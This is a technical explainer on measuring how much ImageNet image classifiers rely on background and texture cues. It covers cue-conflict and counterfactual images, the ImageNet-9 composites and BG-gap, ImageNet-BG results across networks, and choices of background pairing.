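# Testing whether ImageNet classifiers survive changes of background and texture

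## What a shift in background or texture is, and how a test isolates it

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. A classifier can give the right name for the wrong reason. It may answer "cow" because of the pasture behind the animal, or choose a class from an object's surface pattern regardless of its shape. To measure how much of a classifier's accuracy depends on these cues, researchers make versions of ImageNet in which the background or texture changes while the object stays the same.

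The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million images, but in most papers "ImageNet" means a smaller set used in a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this set. It has 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. Each photograph has exactly one label. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier ranks the labelled class highest. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient and counts an image as correct if its label is among the five highest-ranked classes. The winning top-5 error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives as the year the classification contest ended.

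Neither score depends on which part of the image the classifier used. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the labelled object fills 35.8% of the image on average, so a classifier can also use much of what surrounds it. In 2011 the organisers added a task in which the program also has to draw a box around the object, to check whether algorithms learn what the object itself looks like and not just its surroundings.

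### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can classify nearly all of them correctly by the landscape alone. Such a network fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

A made-up example shows why an ordinary test misses a classifier's reliance on background. A test set has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. As in the training set, 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, so the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is 90% accurate. Assigning each animal grass or sand at random lowers the rule's accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing. Swapping the original backgrounds, so that every animal on grass moves to sand and vice versa, lowers it to 10%.

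Here is that rule beside three other imaginary classifiers:

| Classifier | Ordinary test | Random backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Uses only the animal, and reads it correctly 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses the animal on a random half of the photographs (always correctly) and the background on the rest | 95% | 75% | 55% |
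| Always answers "cow" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the ordinary test, the background rule ties with the classifier that uses only the animal, and more photographs of the same kind would not separate them. The half-and-half classifier beats both, so anyone who picks the model with the best ordinary accuracy will pick one that relies partly on grass. The columns with altered backgrounds distinguish the classifiers and roughly measure their reliance on the background. When backgrounds become random, the half-and-half classifier loses 20 points and the pure background rule loses 40. Real networks do not divide their photographs so neatly, but a fall in accuracy still indicates reliance in the same way.

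ImageNet's organisers gathered the validation and test photographs with the same search-and-label procedure they had used for the training photographs, then divided them at random into the two sets. If the training cows mostly stand on grass, the test cows do too. Arjovsky and colleagues point to similar mixing in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the popular version deliberately shuffles them so that the training and test sets hold similar mixes of writers. This shuffling discards the information about which patterns hold from one source to the next, which one needs to tell a stable pattern from an accidental one.

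A classifier can rely heavily on the background even when the background doesn't perfectly predict the animal. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the cows and camels into a small numerical problem in which animal and background match with probability 0.95, 0.97 or 0.99, depending on the training set, and the signal from the animal is a hundredth the size of the signal from the background. The problem is exaggerated, but it fairly represents a tester's worry that a classifier will use a strong, nearly reliable cue instead of a weak, reliable one.

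### The terms

Grass in this example is a *spurious cue*, a feature that goes with the label in the training images but does not make the object what it is. A *background shift* occurs when the pairing of backgrounds with objects differs between the training and test images. Random and swapped backgrounds are both background shifts, and swapping is the more severe.

A *texture shift* changes the surface pattern of the object or image while the object keeps its shape. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, give the example of a cat with the texture of an elephant. Testers apply this systematically in cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Texture is harder to alter cleanly than background because a tester can cut away the background along the object's outline, but has to repaint texture on the object itself while preserving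 the outline.

A *counterfactual image* is a version of an existing image in which one factor, such as the background, is changed and the others are kept the same. For example, it might be the same picture with sand in place of grass.

An *invariant classifier* is one whose output does not change when a chosen cue changes, so a classifier may be invariant to background and still depend heavily on texture. Sauer and Geiger use a generator with separate parts for shape, texture and background (the Counterfactual Generative Network, or CGN) to train a classifier with several output branches, each meant to follow one factor and ignore the others. A claim of invariance also needs an accuracy figure, because a classifier that always outputs "cow" is invariant but useless.

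The technical literature also uses "invariant" in a second, related sense. Arjovsky and colleagues call a predictor invariant if it relies on features for which the same decision rule is the best possible in every training environment, for example in every country where someone photographed cows. This is a property of a predictor across whole datasets, while a test with altered images checks more directly whether the classifier's answer changes when the grass in a picture is changed.

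### Setting one factor and holding the rest

Suppose a tester without editing tools collects photographs of cows on beaches, and accuracy falls by 30 points. The sand may be the cause, but so may other things that tend to change with the background. For example, people may photograph cows on beaches from further away, against the light, or half hidden by dunes.

A tester can isolate the effect of the background by taking a picture of a cow and replacing only what is behind it with sand. The cow's pose, size and lighting stay the same, so if the classifier's answer changes from "cow" to "camel", the sand caused the change. Sauer and Geiger describe this kind of controlled experiment in terms of causal inference. They treat a picture as the output of separate steps that produce the object's shape, its texture and the background. An *intervention* replaces one step and leaves the others alone.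 Because the tester sets the background, a difference in accuracy between the original images and the altered ones measures the effect of the background on that classifier.

Sorting unedited photographs can partly isolate a shift. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on pictures of shop fronts taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system, then built test sets that each changed only the country, the year or the camera. Error rates roughly doubled on shop fronts in France, while changing the year or camera had relatively little effect. But a change of country alters several things at once, including the architecture and the design of the shop fronts, and the test cannot isolate which of them caused the extra errors.

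Editing has the opposite weakness, in that it changes the right factor but seldom leaves everything else unchanged. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues note in *Noise or Signal* (2020) that cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another can leave rough edges and scraps of the old background. These flaws may themselves cause classification errors, so pasted images should be compared with other pasted images. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a classifier scores 90% on the untouched photographs, 80% when every object sits on a new but fitting background, and 60% when the backgrounds are random. The 10-point drop from the untouched set to the fitting set is largely due to the cutting and pasting. Only the 20-point drop from fitting to random backgrounds counts as reliance on the background's class, and subtracting 60 from 90 would overstate it by half. Xiao and colleagues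 built this comparison into ImageNet-9, a background test with nine broad classes.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. If new backgrounds turn 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although 100 answers have changed. Each counterfactual image is paired with its original, so a tester can count those changes.

### When the background is fair evidence

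It can be reasonable to use the background. People use it too, and Xiao and colleagues observe that it may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. The less clear the object is, the more weight the background deserves. In the example of the cows and camels, suppose fog has blurred an animal's outline, so that it favours "camel" by only two to one. The animal stands on grass, which in the training photographs favours "cow" by nine to one. If outline and ground are independent given the class, the odds multiply to give nine to two for "cow", a probability of 82%. On a clear day the outline might favour "camel" by 99 to one, and the odds would then be eleven to one for "camel" despite the grass.

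The best possible classifier for those training photographs therefore relies on grass, mostly in bad weather. In photographs from a place where both animals graze on grass equally often, grass does not help tell them apart. A classifier that keeps its old nine-to-one weighting will still label the foggy animal a cow, and it will be wrong with probability 67%.

Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on what someone wants the classifier to do and where. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) puts more weight on what the label means. Sea turtles mostly appear in the sea and tortoises on land, so the water predicts the label, but a tortoise in the sea is still a tortoise. If a program had to guess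 where a photograph was taken, it should use the water, and the animal would be the spurious cue. In some ImageNet classes, such as "valley", the setting is more or less the object, so a background test has to leave them out.

Whether a classifier should ignore texture is more debatable than whether it should ignore background, because an elephant's hide is part of the elephant. Sauer and Geiger call texture a powerful cue and object only to a classifier that ignores shape. A low score under a texture shift shows that a classifier depends on texture, but showing that it shouldn't requires a further argument about the intended use.

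### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Papers on these tests often describe the altered images as "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training images. The phrase also refers to a different problem, detecting images that belong to none of the classifier's classes. A picture of a cow on the moon still has a right answer, "cow", whereas a picture of an animal from outside the 1,000 classes has none, so the best a classifier can do is report low confidence.

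*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduces separate test sets for classifying known classes and detecting unknown ones. ImageNet-A measures accuracy on difficult photographs of known classes. ImageNet-O measures how well a classifier's confidence separates images of known classes from 2,000 images outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a Tyrannosaurus (ImageNet has only a Triceratops). *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) lists both problems, along with several others, under "robustness". Background and texture tests measure accuracy on known classes, which a good result at detecting unknown classes does not establish.

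### Why the general-purpose variants do not settle the matter

ImageNet-A is one of half a dozen well-known variants that robustness reports often cite together. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C. ImageNet-Sketch comes from a paper by Wang and colleagues, and ImageNet-R from *The Many Faces of Robustness*. Barbu and colleagues made ObjectNet, which shares 113 of its 313 categories with ImageNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022).

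| Test set | What it changes | Why a drop is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 new photographs, gathered by repeating the original procedure | Nothing changes on purpose; the new images are slightly harder |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather and digital damage: 15 types at five strengths | The damage covers object and background alike |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes | Texture changes, but outline, colour and setting can change with it |
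| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketch-like images, matching the validation set in classes and size | Texture, colour and scenery can all vanish together |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 unedited photographs of 200 classes, chosen because a standard network got them wrong | The causes of error are mixed |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs taken by crowd workers to a plan | Background, rotation and viewpoint all vary |

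Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by following the original ImageNet recipe as closely as they could, without changing background or texture, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, scores returned almost to the original level. Others later traced much of the fall to statistical bias in how the set was assembled, and estimated that a drop of 3.6 points remains after correction. Either way, the choice of new photographs can by itself lower a classifier's accuracy by many points, so a tester who also changes the backgrounds cannot tell how much of the loss comes from each.

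ImageNet-R comes closest to a texture test, but a lower error rate on it doesn't by itself show that a network relies less on texture, because the network may just be better overall. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, got 63.9% of the images wrong. When Hendrycks and colleagues added training images repainted in the style of artworks, which weakens the link between texture and class, the error fell to 58.5%. That drop is consistent with less reliance on texture, but ResNet-152, a larger network of the same design trained without repainted images, had an error of 58.7%.

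ImageNet-A is difficult because its photographs were chosen for being misclassified. For dragonflies, for example, the selection started with 81,413 photographs, removed those that ResNet-50 networks classified correctly or nearly so, and ended with 80. Several of the reported failures look like reliance on background, such as predicting a shovel because there is snow or a hummingbird because there is a feeder. Others look like reliance on colour and texture, and still others come from applying a shape too broadly, as when the networks mistake tricycles for bicycles.

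ObjectNet is the best candidate of the six for a background test because it controls the background. Accuracy on it fell by about 40 to 45% compared with ImageNet. But the workers also varied the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argues that the scenes are also cluttered and often contain several objects, while the scoring treats each image as showing only one. A classifier may misclassify an upside-down chair on a crowded bed for any of these reasons, and finding out which requires images that change one factor at a time.

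## Building a background test by cutting out objects and pasting them elsewhere

The most direct way to change only the background of a photograph is to cut out the object and paste it into another photograph. Xiao and colleagues did this with thousands of ImageNet photographs to make ImageNet-9, and the choices they made determine what the test can measure.

### Choosing and cutting the photographs

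A tester has to locate an object before cutting it out. ImageNet has bounding boxes, rectangles that annotators drew around the labelled objects, for only some of its photographs, too few to test all 1,000 classes separately. Xiao and colleagues therefore merged classes using WordNet, the database from which ImageNet takes its classes. WordNet arranges English nouns in a tree from the general to the specific, so classes that share an ancestor can form one group. The nine groups cover 370 of the 1,000 classes: dog (116 classes), bird (52), vehicle (42), reptile (36), carnivore (35, without the dogs), insect (27), musical instrument (26), primate (20) and fish (16). Confusing two classes in the same group, such as two breeds of dog, doesn't count as an error in this test.

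For simplicity, Xiao and colleagues kept only photographs with exactly one bounding box, which is the case for most photographs that have any. They then found the object's outline with GrabCut, a 2004 algorithm available in the OpenCV software library. GrabCut can start from a rectangle, so nobody has to trace the object by hand. It treats everything outside the rectangle as background, compares the colours inside and outside, and adjusts the boundary until it separates the two as well as possible. Because it uses only colours and edges, its cutout of a brown dog on brown earth may be missing a leg or include a patch of soil.

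Several filters followed:

- Networks usually receive a cropped version of each photograph, so Xiao and colleagues dropped photographs in which the crop would remove half or more of the bounding box.
- They dropped photographs on which GrabCut failed.
- For versions that show only the background, they dropped photographs whose box covered more than 90% of the image, because little more than a black rectangle would remain.

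They also checked the test images by hand, using a viewing tool they made. They removed cut-outs that still carried much of the old background or missed the object altogether. They also removed background-only images in which an object of the class was still visible, for example because an annotator had boxed only one of two dogs. They did not check the training images this way, so a network trained on one of the altered versions learns from rougher cut-outs than those in the test.

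Finally, they balanced the classes by removing photographs at random, and reduced every version to the size of the smallest. That left 5,045 training and 450 test images per class, or 45,405 and 4,050 in all. They also made IN-9L for training better networks. It has about four times as many photographs because it includes those without bounding boxes.

The filtering favours objects that are easy to cut out, probably single, clearly visible objects against a contrasting background. The background is more useful for classification when the object is small or half hidden, so ImageNet-9 may understate how much classifiers rely on backgrounds in ordinary photographs.

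### The eight versions

From this one set of photographs Xiao and colleagues made eight versions, counting the unaltered one.

| Version | Object | Background | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | Ordinary accuracy on the nine classes |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle over the whole box | Unchanged | Background, plus the size and place of the box |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with strips of the background | Unchanged | Background, with a less visible box |
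| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | Background plus the object's outline |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | The object alone |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another photograph of the same class | The object with a fitting background, after pasting |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a photograph of a random class | The object with an uninformative background |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a photograph of the next class in a fixed order | The object with a consistently wrong background |

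To make Only-BG-T, Xiao and colleagues took the largest horizontal or vertical strip of the photograph that lies outside the bounding box, repeated it until it covered the whole image, and used the result to fill the box. The three Mixed versions use Only-BG-T images as backgrounds. When a dog is pasted into a photograph of a bird, the bird has therefore already been covered, although parts of the repeated strip may show around the dog.

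Mixed-Next is a more severe test than Mixed-Rand. In Mixed-Rand, the background's class is drawn at random, so if all nine classes are equally likely, about one object in nine gets a background from its own class. In Mixed-Next, the background always comes from the next class in a fixed order, so it never matches the object's class. If the order began dog, bird, vehicle, every dog would get a background from a bird image and every bird one from a vehicle image.

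A tester could fill the hole more convincingly with a learned inpainting model, a network trained to complete missing parts of pictures. Xiao and colleagues chose not to, because such a model may have learned which objects tend to appear together. They give the example of a flower picture with a piece missing, which the model may fill with an insect because it has learned that an insect is most plausible there. The "background-only" image would then contain a new insect, and a classifier that answered "insect" would seem to have recognised the class from the flower. They add that the more advanced methods can be slow, and inaccurate when the hole is large, as it is in many ImageNet photographs. A repeated strip of background looks artificial, but it adds nothing that wasn't already in the background.

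### Object size leaks into the background-only images

Removing an object leaves some information about it in the image. The black rectangle in Only-BG-B shows how large the object was, and size correlates with class in these photographs. Even the strips in Only-BG-T leave a recognisable patch.

Xiao and colleagues measured this leak with a network trained on Only-FG, where every object stands on black. The network had never seen a background, so scenery should not have helped it. It still classified 23.6% of the Only-BG-B images and 22.6% of the Only-BG-T images correctly, about twice the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes. A network trained on Mixed-Rand, where backgrounds carry no information about the class, scored about 15%. Xiao and colleagues describe the leak as small, but it still matters for a background-only test because a score in the low twenties could come from the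 size of the hole alone.

An object's outline reveals much more about its class. A network trained and tested on No-FG, which contains black silhouettes of the objects, scored 70.9%, while one trained and tested on Only-BG-T scored 50.3%. Despite its name, No-FG is therefore a poor choice for measuring what the background alone contributes.

Comparing two composites largely avoids the leak, because Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand contain the same objects.

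### The BG-gap

The BG-gap is a classifier's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. It measures how many points of accuracy the classifier loses when the background no longer indicates the right class. The ImageNet-9 figures in this section come from the preprint that Xiao and colleagues released on 17 June 2020. Some may differ from those in the version they presented in 2021 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. For example, Xiao and colleagues report in the conference abstract that deliberately chosen backgrounds can mislead a classifier on up to 88% of objects, while the figure in the preprint is 87.5%.

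For example, a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scored 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, so its BG-gap is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points. The table compares it with a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN-9L (nine classes) | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 20.7 | 14.3 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 19.9 | 6.0 |

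Measured from the original photographs, the two networks seem to depend on backgrounds almost equally, losing 20.7 and 19.9 points. But the BG-gap of the network trained on nine classes is more than twice as large. That network loses 6.4 points from Original to Mixed-Same, while the other loses 13.9, even though the new backgrounds still come from the right class.

Pasting accounts for at least part of that step. Its flaws occur in both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, so the BG-gap largely excludes them.

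Mixed-Same accuracy can reflect background mismatches as well as pasting damage, because the groups are broad. Sea turtles and desert lizards are both reptiles, so a sea turtle on desert sand counts as having a fitting background. A network that has learned to expect sea turtles in water may lose accuracy on such images, and the BG-gap doesn't include that loss. This could matter most for a network trained on 1,000 classes, since such specific pairings can help it tell the classes apart. The 6.0-point gap therefore measures reliance on the background's broad class and may leave out reliance on more specific background features. A compositing check, which pastes each object back onto its own surroundings, helps separate the effect of these mismatches from pasting damage.

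### What the 2020 networks did

Xiao and colleagues found that a network can learn a fair amount from backgrounds alone. They trained ResNet-50 on each of the three versions with the object removed, then tested it on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy was 42.1% after training on Only-BG-B, 48.9% after No-FG and 49.1% after Only-BG-T. They summarise these results as 40–50%. They give the same range for the tests on background-only images, but their full results for those tests include higher figures, such as the 70.9% for silhouettes.

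A network that can use the background may not do so when the object is in plain view, so Xiao and colleagues measured the BG-gap. It was above zero for every network in the comparison, ranging from 12.6 to 22.0 points for five networks trained on IN-9L and from 6.0 to 13.6 points for five trained on ImageNet.

The ImageNet-trained networks also did worse on background-only images, scoring 12–21% on Only-BG-T against 42–46% for the networks trained on IN-9L. Part of this difference may come from their larger set of classes. A network with 1,000 classes can label an empty lake shore "lakeside", which is sensible but belongs to none of the nine groups. Anyone who tests such a network on ImageNet-9 has to map its predictions to the nine groups and should report how they handle predictions that fall outside them.

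Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations for the smaller BG-gaps of ImageNet-trained networks. The first is that telling 116 kinds of dog apart forces a network to rely on the dog itself, because different breeds have similar backgrounds. To test this, they took 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine groups, 144 in all, and trained networks on the same photographs with finer or coarser labels. The network trained on all 144 labels had a BG-gap of 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than the network trained on the nine broad labels had, and its accuracy on Original was lower.

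The other explanation is that ImageNet has more photographs. Xiao and colleagues varied the size of the training set from a quarter of ImageNet-9 to four times its size, and the BG-gap hardly changed. But in their full table of results, a ResNet-50 trained on the small Original set has a gap of 20.2 points and one trained on IN-9L has a gap of 14.3, so more photographs may help more than that experiment suggests. Neither explanation accounts for a gap as low as 6 points, and Xiao and colleagues leave the question open.

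ImageNet-trained networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on every version of the test, including those with only a background. As ImageNet accuracy increased, scores rose faster on the composites than on backgrounds alone, and the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand tended to narrow. Better networks got more information from the background and were also misled by it less. All of these networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the gap is in current classifiers.

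#### The photographs that need their background

To count the photographs that depend on their backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues tested a network on three versions of each photograph: the untouched picture, the object on a random background, and the background alone. They counted a photograph as needing its background if the network classified the untouched picture correctly but got the object wrong on a random background. This was true of about 35% of photographs for a network trained on Original. In only about 3% of cases, the network recognised the object on a random background but gave the untouched picture the same wrong answer as the background alone.

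The 35% figure probably overstates how much the network depends on backgrounds, because the count compares untouched photographs with pasted ones. The network's accuracy falls by 32 points from Original (86.0%) to Mixed-Rand (53.6%), but 12 of those points are already lost on Mixed-Same (73.8%), where the new background fits the object. Some photographs counted as background-dependent may have been misclassified because a bad cut removed part of the object. A stricter count would also require the network to recognise the pasted object in Mixed-Same.

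### Training on random backgrounds

Training on images of objects pasted onto random backgrounds might remove a classifier's reliance on background. Xiao and colleagues tried this by training ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9 and testing it on all the others. The table gives the results relevant to backgrounds, with IN-9L in the last row for comparison.

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Only-BG-T | BG-gap |
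|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.5% | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 23.0 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 14.6% | −0.2 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 8.2% | −4.8 |
| IN-9L | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 14.3 |

Training on Mixed-Rand closed the gap. Compared with training on Original, it raised accuracy by 18 points on Mixed-Rand (Xiao and colleagues write 17.3 in their text, but the figures in their table give 17.95) and by 22 points on Mixed-Next. The other methods they tried had much less effect. For example, training the network to resist small deliberate changes to the pixels did not reduce the gap.

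The Mixed-Same row shows that the random backgrounds made the difference. That network also trained on pasted objects, so it had the same exposure to cut edges, but its gap is if anything larger than that of the network trained on untouched photographs.

In the same row, the Mixed-Rand network scores 12.7 points lower on Original than the network trained on Original. The Mixed-Same network, which still uses backgrounds, scores 10.9 points lower. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from training on composites and testing on real photographs, and less than 2 points from making the backgrounds random. Cleaner cut-outs, or a mixture of composites and untouched photographs, might recover some of it.

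Mixed-Next pastes each object onto a background from the next class in the order, so if birds come just after dogs, a bird background always goes with the label "dog". A network trained on these images apparently learned this rule, since it did very well on Mixed-Next, poorly on everything else, and worse than chance on backgrounds alone. Counterfactual training images therefore have to break the link between background and label, rather than replace it with another by using consistently wrong backgrounds.

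The last row shows that ranking classifiers by the gap alone can mislead. The IN-9L network has a gap of 14.3 points and clearly uses backgrounds, but it was trained on four times as many ordinary photographs and beats the Mixed-Rand network on Mixed-Rand itself, 75.6% to 71.5%. IN-9L would therefore be the better choice for unfamiliar backgrounds despite its larger gap, at least if those backgrounds resemble the ones in Mixed-Rand.

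### ImageNet-BG: traced outlines and fine classes

The nine broad groups and the rough GrabCut outlines both resulted from what ImageNet offered in 2020. For *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) could start from ImageNet-S, which provides pixel-by-pixel object masks for ImageNet photographs. They used these masks to cut out objects from ImageNet's own fine classes, such as "maypole" or "coffee mug", and placed them on two kinds of background. The "real" backgrounds are photographs of scenes from SUN397 and surface patterns from the Describable Textures Dataset. The "abstract" ones include plain white, plain black and random noise.

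The set has 434,121 images, including the unaltered originals. Piekarek and Szyc intend it mainly for testing, so it has no training part. They also released the program that makes the images. The set's name can be confused with that of an unrelated set, ImageNet-Bg. *Overcoming Shortcut Problem in VLM for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces that set, which contains 48,285 ImageNet photographs with the objects removed and tests whether a system detects that no known class is present.

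A cut-out object can be hard to recognise even with a good mask, so Piekarek and Szyc had people rate each class. The raters considered the cut-outs' detail, cropping, size and distinctiveness, then graded the class overall as "bad", "questionable" (one star), "ok" (two), "good" (three) or "very good" (four). A tester can use the grades to leave out classes whose objects are hard to recognise once cut out.

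The next table shows accuracy on unaltered photographs and the points lost on new backgrounds for eight of the thirteen networks that Piekarek and Szyc tested. The networks range from AlexNet (2012) to designs from around 2022.

| Network | Unaltered, all classes | Lost on abstract backgrounds | Lost on real backgrounds | Lost on real backgrounds, four-star classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.1% | 20.2 | 25.4 | 22.4 |
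| MobileNet V3 | 75.8% | 14.9 | 24.3 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 11.1 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| ViT-L | 81.8% | 11.4 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| SwinV2-B | 83.6% | 8.6 | 12.9 | 7.7 |
| EfficientNet V2-M | 84.3% | 8.2 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| MaxViT-T | 84.5% | 8.1 | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 5.3 | 9.5 | 4.9 |

As with ImageNet-9, the more accurate networks usually lose less accuracy. ViT-L is an exception, since its ordinary accuracy is slightly better than ResNet-152's but its loss is larger. ConvNeXt-L does best in every column, but the size of its loss depends on which classes are included. It loses 9.5 points on all classes and 4.9 on those with four stars, so any result quoted from ImageNet-BG should state which star ratings it covers. The 6.4% that Piekarek and Szyc report in their abstract matches the average for classes with three or four stars. They obtained real backgrounds in three ways, and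 ConvNeXt-L lost 6.1, 6.1 and 7.0 points on them.

Piekarek and Szyc subtract accuracy on composites from accuracy on untouched photographs, so these losses include whatever damage the cutting and pasting did and are not BG-gaps. In a rough comparison between composites, ConvNeXt-L loses 4.2 points more on real backgrounds than on abstract ones, and MobileNet V3 loses 9.4 more. Both kinds of image went through the same cutting, so the extra loss must have something to do with what is in the background. It still isn't equivalent to a BG-gap, because a blank or noisy background does not resemble the setting in which the object usually appears.

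#### What fine classes reveal

Using fine classes lets a tester see which objects account for the losses. Piekarek and Szyc list the ten classes whose accuracy drops most, averaged over all the networks, and all ten have only one or two stars. Accuracy on maypoles falls from 98.4% to 10.2% on real backgrounds, on basketballs from 96.4% to 21.9%, and on neck braces from 73.7% to 0.4%. The list also includes seat belts, horse carts and two kinds of military headgear.

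Many ImageNet classes are things that people wear or use, or that form part of something larger. If the mask covers only the labelled object, cutting out a bearskin hat removes the soldier wearing it as well as the parade ground. A seat belt without a seat or a passenger is a strip of webbing that a person might not recognise either. For such classes, whoever draws the mask partly decides where the object ends and the background begins, so a large drop in accuracy may reflect that decision as much as the classifier's reliance on a spurious cue.

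Leaving out classes with few stars removes images that no classifier could fairly be expected to name, but it also removes the classes where networks rely most on the surroundings, which may well include basketballs, with two stars. The accuracy loss on four-star classes is better evidence that a classifier relies on the background when it doesn't need to, while the loss on all classes is closer to the total effect of taking objects out of their settings. Reporting both avoids having to decide which classes are fair to include.

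Accuracy on some classes improves with a new background. For hooks, it rises from 35.9% to 44.7% on real backgrounds and 67.3% on abstract ones, and for pomegranates, from 65.4% to 77.8% and 83.8%. This is probably because the original photographs contain other things a network could name, and cutting out the labelled object leaves them behind. These gains offset some of the losses in the average over all classes.

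ImageNet-9 has only nine broad groups, so it misses most of the effect of background on individual classes. Basketballs aren't in any of the groups, and a network that mistakes one dog breed for another when the lawn is removed is still marked correct. The remaining errors are cruder, such as calling a dog a fish because of the water, which makes them easier to attribute to the background. In a test with finer classes, slight damage to a dog's outline may be enough to make a network confuse two breeds, so errors from pasting probably affect the results more.

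#### What better masks leave undone

Accurate masks leave less of the old background around an object and make it possible to test classes with few usable bounding boxes. They don't correct the lighting, sharpness or angle of view, all of which can clash with the new scene, so a control like Mixed-Same is still necessary.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) reuses the ImageNet-S masks in the same way to test a network that masks parts of the image with noise. The researchers expected this network to cope better with changed backgrounds, but when they pasted ImageNet objects onto randomly selected backgrounds, it lost about as much accuracy as an ordinary network. The paper also shows example images on which only the masking network stayed correct, but the researchers selected them for that reason, so they can't outweigh the average result.

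To measure a true BG-gap for fine classes, a tester also has to paste each object into another photograph of its own class, after removing the object already there, and compare accuracy on these composites with accuracy on the random backgrounds. This control requires enough photographs with masks in every class, and a shortage of annotated photographs led Xiao and colleagues to use nine broad classes.

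## Choosing which background each object gets, and the object's size and place

The result of a background test depends on which background goes behind which object, even when the cut-outs are good. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, found that 14 classifiers averaged 57.7% with one way of matching objects to backgrounds and 43.7% with another, although both tests used the same objects and backgrounds. Testers can match objects to backgrounds in four main ways.

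| Background behind each object | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random | How accurate is the classifier, on average, when the background carries no information about the object? |
| From a fixed wrong class | What happens when the background always suggests the same wrong answer? |
| The worst one for this classifier and this object | Does any background in the collection make this classifier fail on this object? |
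| From one hard pairing of labels, the same for every classifier | How much accuracy does each classifier lose on a difficult test that all of them share? |

Mixed-Rand uses random backgrounds and Mixed-Next a fixed wrong class, though a different order of classes might make Mixed-Next easier or harder.

### The worst background for one classifier

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds for a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. On random backgrounds, the same network got 24.4% of objects wrong.

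Some backgrounds are far more misleading than others. The worst background from an insect photograph made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. The network misclassified 66.55% of those objects as insects on at least one insect background, so the worst background alone was enough for most of them. Most insect backgrounds had much less effect.

The 87.5% figure shows that most objects have a background that misleads the network, but not that such a background is likely to come up. The same network would also score worse if the search covered more backgrounds. If every background had an independent 1% chance of misleading the network, a search through 200 of them would find a misleading one for 87% of objects.

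Accuracy on the worst background for each object, searched for separately for each classifier, is also a poor basis for ranking classifiers. For example, two classifiers might be tested on the same 100 backgrounds. Classifier A fails on one background for every object. Classifier B never fails on half of the objects, but fails on 50 of the backgrounds for each of the others. On random backgrounds, A scores 99% and B scores 75%. On the worst background for each object, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, so B ranks higher even though A is the better choice for almost any use.

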